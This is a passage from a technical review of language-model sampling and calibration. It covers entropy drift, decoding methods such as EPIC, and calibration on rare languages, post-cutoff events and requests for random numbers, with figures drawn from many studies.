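Among excerpts sampled from Qwen2.5-14B, those with the lowest entropy were repetitive lists or word-for-word copies of Wikipedia articles, those in the middle read well, and those with the highest entropy were gibberish. An automatic measure of similarity to human text was also lower at both extremes than in the middle.

### Why rare tokens might derail a model

Cao and colleagues explain the difference between text and code with a simplified model that learns only token frequencies. If the model generates a token that it saw exactly once in training, it derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with higher entropy. The chance of derailing at each step is the share of the training data made up of tokens seen once. Kalai and Vempala used the same kind of quantity to predict invented facts. If that chance is 0.02% per step and derailing adds 5 nats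 of entropy, 18% of texts have derailed after 1,000 steps and the average entropy has risen by 0.9 nats.

Token frequencies in language roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a. Rare tokens make up less of the text when a is larger. With m training tokens, the share of tokens seen once is proportional to m^(1/a − 1), so the simplified model predicts a scaling exponent of 1/a − 1.

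| Dataset | Power-law exponent a | Predicted scaling exponent | Measured, older families | Measured, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Contest code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The prediction matches the observed order, since code improves much faster than text. When a is close to 1, more data keeps bringing in new rare tokens, so the chance of derailing hardly falls. But the comparison rests on three datasets, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge is too few to establish the relationship. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is possible only if a is above 1, so it doesn't strictly apply to Wikipedia. A real model has seen nearly every token in its vocabulary many times, so the argument has to be about rare ideas and combinations of words, whose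 frequencies were not measured here.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Developers have long dealt with drift by changing the next-token distribution before sampling from it. Lowering the temperature τ below 1 raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, which favors the more likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p. Min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

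These methods work because small errors at each step add up to a large error over a whole text. If 0.05% of the probability at each step falls on tokens that make no sense there, 39% of 1,000-token texts contain at least one such token.

But a cutoff can't tell a nonsensical token from one that is merely uncommon. In the Canberra example, suppose a model has learned the true probabilities exactly:

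| Sampling method | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Log loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.816 | 0.677 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | infinite | 0.530 |
| Most probable token only | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Expected log loss is lowest at the true probabilities, so any change to them raises it. If an adjustment sets the probability of Melbourne to zero, Melbourne never appears in the sampled texts, and the share that say Sydney no longer estimates how often people write Sydney.

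A cutoff excludes a much larger share of human passages than of human tokens. If the removed tokens together make up 3% of human text and occur independently, only about 5% of 100-token human passages have a probability above zero.

Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real models. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered entropy but raised log loss on human text. The temperature that closed the gap between the two was similar for small and large models, which fits the finding that they drift at similar rates. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. The Llama 3 models were an exception, but Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with how their code handled those models' tokens.

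This explains how chatbots write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. Developers accept the higher log loss because users usually want one good answer, not a sample of everything people might write. The higher loss matters more when a program combines many sampled answers or generates training data for other models, since both uses depend on variety.

### Matching entropy without raising the loss

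A cutoff looks only at how probable a token is now. The methods that preserve log loss also look at what would come after it. Cao and colleagues adjust each candidate token v with a weight α:

adjusted probability of v ∝ q(v | x)^(1+α) · exp(−α · F(v))

F(v) is the future entropy, the model's expected entropy over the rest of the text if the next token is v. Suppose two tokens start with the same low probability, but the rest of the text would have 10 nats more entropy after the second than after the first. With α = 0.1, the second token's probability falls to 37% of the first's. An uncommon word that leads to ordinary text therefore loses much less probability than a word that leads to gibberish.

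They prove that this procedure can make a model's entropy match its log loss as closely as desired without raising the log loss, if another model can learn to predict future entropy accurately. The procedure chooses α separately for each step, working backward from the last token, so that no choice raises the log loss. It isn't practical as written because it needs a separate predictor for each step and each candidate token, or about 100 million for texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000.

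Braverman and colleagues had already tried a version that looks one token ahead and takes less compute. It lowered the perplexity of text generated by a small recurrent network by almost 20 points.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, developed EPIC, a method of this kind that is fast enough to be practical. They tested it with a lookahead of four tokens. It uses a single α, which developers fit by minimizing log loss on held-out text. Calculating the future entropy of every token in the vocabulary would be too slow, so EPIC first rules out tokens that the random draw can't select, whatever their future entropy is. Ahmed and Singh estimate that about four candidates per step need the full calculation.

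In their tests, the entropy of EPIC's text stayed close to the target log loss, while top-k, top-p and min-p sampling missed it even after tuning. They also prove that the adjustment doesn't raise log loss. However, their proof that it matches future entropy to the true value only covers contexts from human text, so for contexts that the model wrote itself, the evidence is experimental.

The gains in writing quality were modest. ChatGPT-5 judged each method's output against min-p sampling's, and EPIC won 58% of the comparisons on stories and 56% on news summaries. The best results among the other methods were 54% and 52%. EPIC's stories also overlapped less with one another than those of every other method except a high-temperature baseline that mostly produced gibberish.

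On school mathematics problems, EPIC scored 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for always choosing the most probable token. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that the test had only 82 problems and that EPIC got five more right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) uses entropy to decide how many continuations a search explores at each step, with more where the model is uncertain. The search then returns the most probable text it finds, after adjusting the probabilities for length. This improved accuracy on mathematics, code and science questions, where one right answer is enough. But the search's outputs reflect the probabilities that log loss rewards less closely than samples do, because always returning the likeliest text doesn't show how often the model would have written something else.

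## Contexts unlike the training text

A model's own output or a user's prompt can create contexts that rarely occur in human text. People ask for answers in invented formats, about last week's news, or about towns that few web pages mention. Pretraining shaped the model's predictions for such prompts only to the extent that similar text occurred in the corpus.

### Each context counts as often as it occurs

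A model's excess loss is an average over contexts:

excess loss = Σ_x P(x) · KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))

P(x) is the share of training positions that have context x. Long contexts rarely repeat word for word, so in practice x stands for a kind of context, such as all questions in an unusual format.

Suppose that two tokens can follow some context, each half the time, but the model gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its extra loss there is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. The effect on the average depends on how common the context is:

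| Share of training positions | Occurrences in 15 trillion tokens | Extra average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 150 billion | 0.005 |
| One in a million | 15 million | 0.0000005 |
| One in a trillion | 15 | 0.0000000000005 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

In 15 trillion training tokens, a context with a frequency of one in a million occurs 15 million times, and each occurrence produces as large a gradient on the logits as it would in a common context. But the same weights are used in every other context. Completely correcting an error of 0.5 nats in the rare context lowers the average loss by only 0.0000005 nats per token, so the average rises if the correction raises the loss elsewhere by more than that. A network with limited capacity therefore barely corrects such an error unless it can do so with almost no harm to its other predictions. A context with a frequency of one in a trillion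 also provides too little data, because it occurs only about 15 times. If a token's true probability there is 50%, its observed frequency is typically off by about 13 percentage points.

In the last row, the corpus doesn't define a true probability, because there is nothing to count. Suppose two models make identical predictions in every context in the corpus, but after a sentence nobody has written, one gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and the other gives Sydney 0.99. Their expected losses are equal, so strict propriety gives no reason to prefer either. Their predictions after the new sentence depend on generalization, meaning how the network's design, its starting weights and what it learned from other contexts carry over to a new context.

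Some of this freedom shows up in real models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared pretrained models that differed only in their random seed, measuring disagreement as the average KL divergence between the models' pooled prediction and each model's own. The models disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text. Larger models disagreed less on both specialized and ordinary text.

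Judging a model in an unfamiliar context requires a standard other than text frequencies, such as the correct answer, the later course of events or a distribution that the user specified. Most recent tests also use chat models, whose further training itself affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the base model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than one that had also undergone preference alignment. Comparing a chat model's calibration on familiar and unfamiliar prompts is therefore more informative than measuring it on unfamiliar prompts alone.

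### Unusual formats

Some base models were well calibrated when given five solved examples but had large calibration errors in the intent classification study, which gave them no solved examples. Other differences between the two studies may explain part of the gap.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) changed only the prompt format. The model answered only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, chosen on ordinary prompts to keep the rate of wrong answers below 10%. With that threshold, the rate was 7.8% for prompts in formal academic wording and 20.3% for a template that asked for reasoning steps. A new threshold, chosen on examples of the reasoning template, lowered the latter rate to 6.7%. Confidence still separated better answers from worse ones, but a given confidence level no longer corresponded to the same chance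 of being right.

### Questions written to catch people out

Trick questions are unusual because their writers select them by how people answer, and this kind of selection can make any forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If a test writer keeps the 300 it got wrong and 100 of the others, the model will be right on only 25% of the test despite its 70% confidence. The test breaks Dawid's condition that whoever picks the cases must not know their outcomes.

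Common misconceptions cause a different problem, because a model that matches p repeats a myth as often as writers do.

Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on questions about misconceptions when models chose among lettered options, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not test free-text answers to such questions. Their closest test was SimpleQA, whose writers kept questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Base models stayed calibrated on it. However, the writers used other models' mistakes to select the questions, so the selection favored difficult questions in general, not specifically those on which the tested models were overconfident.

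### Rare topics and languages

A third paper, *Beyond calibration* (October 2026), separated a change of language from a change of topic. It measured the confidence of two chat models before they answered three sets of questions: English trivia, the same kind of trivia translated into the Indian language Marathi, and questions about local matters in the Marathi-speaking region.

| Questions | ECE, GPT-5.4 | ECE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
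|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.071 |
| Trivia translated into Marathi | 0.205 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.378 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4 and a moderate difference to Claude, while local knowledge made a large difference to both. On the local questions, confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.521 and 0.558, where 0.5 is chance. Because the comparison is within each model, further training alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the comparison can't show how a base model would have done.

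### Events after the data ends

A model's probabilities describe text written before its training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) shows this by comparing the probabilities of past-tense and future-tense verbs after "In [year] there" for different years. Across 13 models, including some from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, the year in which the favored tense switched from past to future was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. So a model whose data ends in 2023 may predict "will" after "In 2025 there", which suited its training text but is a bad prediction for text written now.

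Several groups have trained base models only on old text, so they can test the models on decades of later events. *Introducing talkie*, the 2026 announcement of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on no text from after 1930, measured the model's log loss on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise around the cutoffs of several historical models.

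A forecaster who knows nothing about a coming event should spread her probability widely, so her loss can be higher without her calibration being worse. These results show that the models had less information about later events, but not whether their probabilities accounted for that.

Models trained mainly on modern text can have the reverse problem with historical text. *Chronologic* (2026) found that they could do worse than random guessing on multiple-choice tests made from such text, while talkie's base model had the best Brier scores. Some answers were long enough for their style to affect their probability, so a modern-sounding wrong answer could get a higher probability than the authentic one.

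Forecasting questions come closer to a test of calibration, though studies have so far used chat models. These studies usually count only the error on "yes" in the Brier score, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used questions from before and after each model's cutoff, and told the models to ignore what they knew about the outcomes of the earlier ones. The Brier score jumped by about 0.13 at GPT-5.1's cutoff and by about 0.17 at DeepSeek-V3.2's. On average, models scored 0.11 before the cutoff and 0.24 after it, while human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same questions. The models had evidently recalled many of the earlier outcomes despite the instruction, and they did about as well as people when they could not.

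*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found almost no such jump on prediction markets. For every Claude model it tested, the Brier scores before and after the cutoff differed by no more than 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.196 before and 0.186 after. The cutoff did matter for prominent events, which were easy to predict when the model could have memorized them and hard when they were new. Many markets concern matters that few people write about, so the models probably had little to recall even for events before the cutoff. A Brier score combines calibration with refinement, so neither study shows whether events that a model gave a 70% chance happened 70% of the time.

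### Requests to draw from a stated distribution

When a user asks for a random number from 1 to 30, the request defines the correct distribution, which gives each number probability 1/30. Pretraining instead rewards a model for matching how often each number follows such requests in text, and people are poor at choosing randomly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites pooled psychological studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit from 0 to 9 said 7.

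Ansari computed each number's exact probability instead of sampling. This meant multiplying the probability of each of the number's spellings by the chance that the model then stops, and adding up the results. The base models were given two solved examples first, and the instruction-tuned models had to continue from "Answer: ". The table gives the total variation distance from uniform for five of the 15 pairs of models. The largest possible distance for 30 numbers is 0.967.

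| Model | Distance, base | Distance, instruction-tuned | Favorite number, base | Favorite number, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |

Instruction tuning moved the distribution further from uniform in all 15 pairs and raised the median distance from 0.196 to 0.739. Gemma's tuned version gave 17 a probability of nearly 1. The base models were closer to uniform, but they typically chose 1 or the highest number less than half as often as the numbers in between, on average. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had found the same contrast by sampling from Llama 3.1 and four versions of it with further training. Those four versions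 strongly favored 7.

Telling an instruction-tuned model what not to choose doesn't make its choices random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model picked 42 in 78% of its draws from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of draws.

Base models do much worse when the distribution isn't uniform. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models that a coin lands on heads X% of the time and measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip. Base models gave heads about 60% to 80% whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when X was 0 or 100. Larger Pythia models did no better than small ones.

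Including example flips in the prompt improved the predictions more than stating the percentage did. As few as three flips clearly helped, although even 100 did not bring the predictions all the way to the right distribution. Text often continues its own patterns, so a model gets extensive training in extending sequences during pretraining.

Text in which writers state a coin's bias and then report real flips is probably much rarer. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, searched 500,000 web pages and 500,000 Wikipedia articles for sequences of at least ten coin flips and found none. A search of 115,000 documents from a statistics forum found 13. Most strings of H and T in large corpora came from computer code, and in those strings an H was followed by another H 62% to 81% of the time. The chat models in the study instead switched between heads and tails too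 often, so they can't have copied this pattern from those strings. Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that it comes from a broader learned idea of what randomness looks like.

Fine-tuning on the missing kind of context can bring a model's samples closer to the target distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models that had already been trained further after pretraining. Each prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, and one version of the method used ordinary log loss on numbers drawn from that distribution. The distance between the models' samples and the target fell by a median factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution absent from the fine-tuning and on new parameter values for the familiar kinds. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such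 as naming a random city, but many got worse at school arithmetic.

### Whether a broad corpus is enough

However, few prompts may be truly unfamiliar, because the web contains so many kinds of text. Base models stayed calibrated on all four of Nakkiran and colleagues' question sets when they answered directly, even though they weren't trained specifically on those sets. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, since combining its answers to several paraphrases hardly improved its calibration. The chat version was more sensitive to wording.

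Calibration also seems to hold on ordinary web text from after the training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probability of the top token to recalibrate 45 pretrained checkpoints from four model families on text collected in August 2026. This lowered the log loss by less than 0.34%, which is less than 0.007 nats per token for a model with a loss of 2 nats per token.

This is good evidence that average calibration persists over time, but an average can hide large errors in a small share of contexts. If a model gave a token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 in 1% of contexts, the errors would add only 0.005 nats to the average log loss. Applying a single adjustment to all contexts might not reveal these errors, because errors elsewhere could cancel them out.

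For question sets, the reply depends on an assumption that Nakkiran and colleagues state in a footnote. Their theorem requires the model to be locally loss-optimal on the question set, but pretraining can at best make it so on the whole corpus. They assume that local optimality on the corpus carries over to each question set, which they find plausible if the set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text.

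Suppose a model's 70%-confident answers are right 70% of the time, except on one kind of question, where they are right only 50% of the time. This kind accounts for one in 10,000 of those answers. Overall, the answers are right 69.998% of the time, so lowering the model's confidence on all of them would reduce the loss by practically nothing. Lowering it to 50% only on the unusual questions would save 0.087 nats on each of them, or 0.000009 nats per answer overall. Training would have to respond to that small gain, and the network would have to distinguish the unusual questions from the rest. If the corpus contained none of them, the correction would not reduce the training loss at all. The model could therefore be locally optimal on the corpus and still be overconfident by 20 percentage points on these questions.

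The training text probably covers school mathematics and trivia, since the web is full of both. It is much less likely to cover local questions in Marathi or a newly invented format.

The biased coin shows that a model can predict badly even when the words in the prompt are familiar. If a model gives heads 70% after reading that the coin lands on heads 20% of the time, its extra loss averages 0.53 nats when the flip follows the stated probability. The model could correct this by using the number in the prompt. But the correction lowers the training loss only if the corpus contains such sentences followed by flips that match the stated probabilities, and the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested had not learned it.
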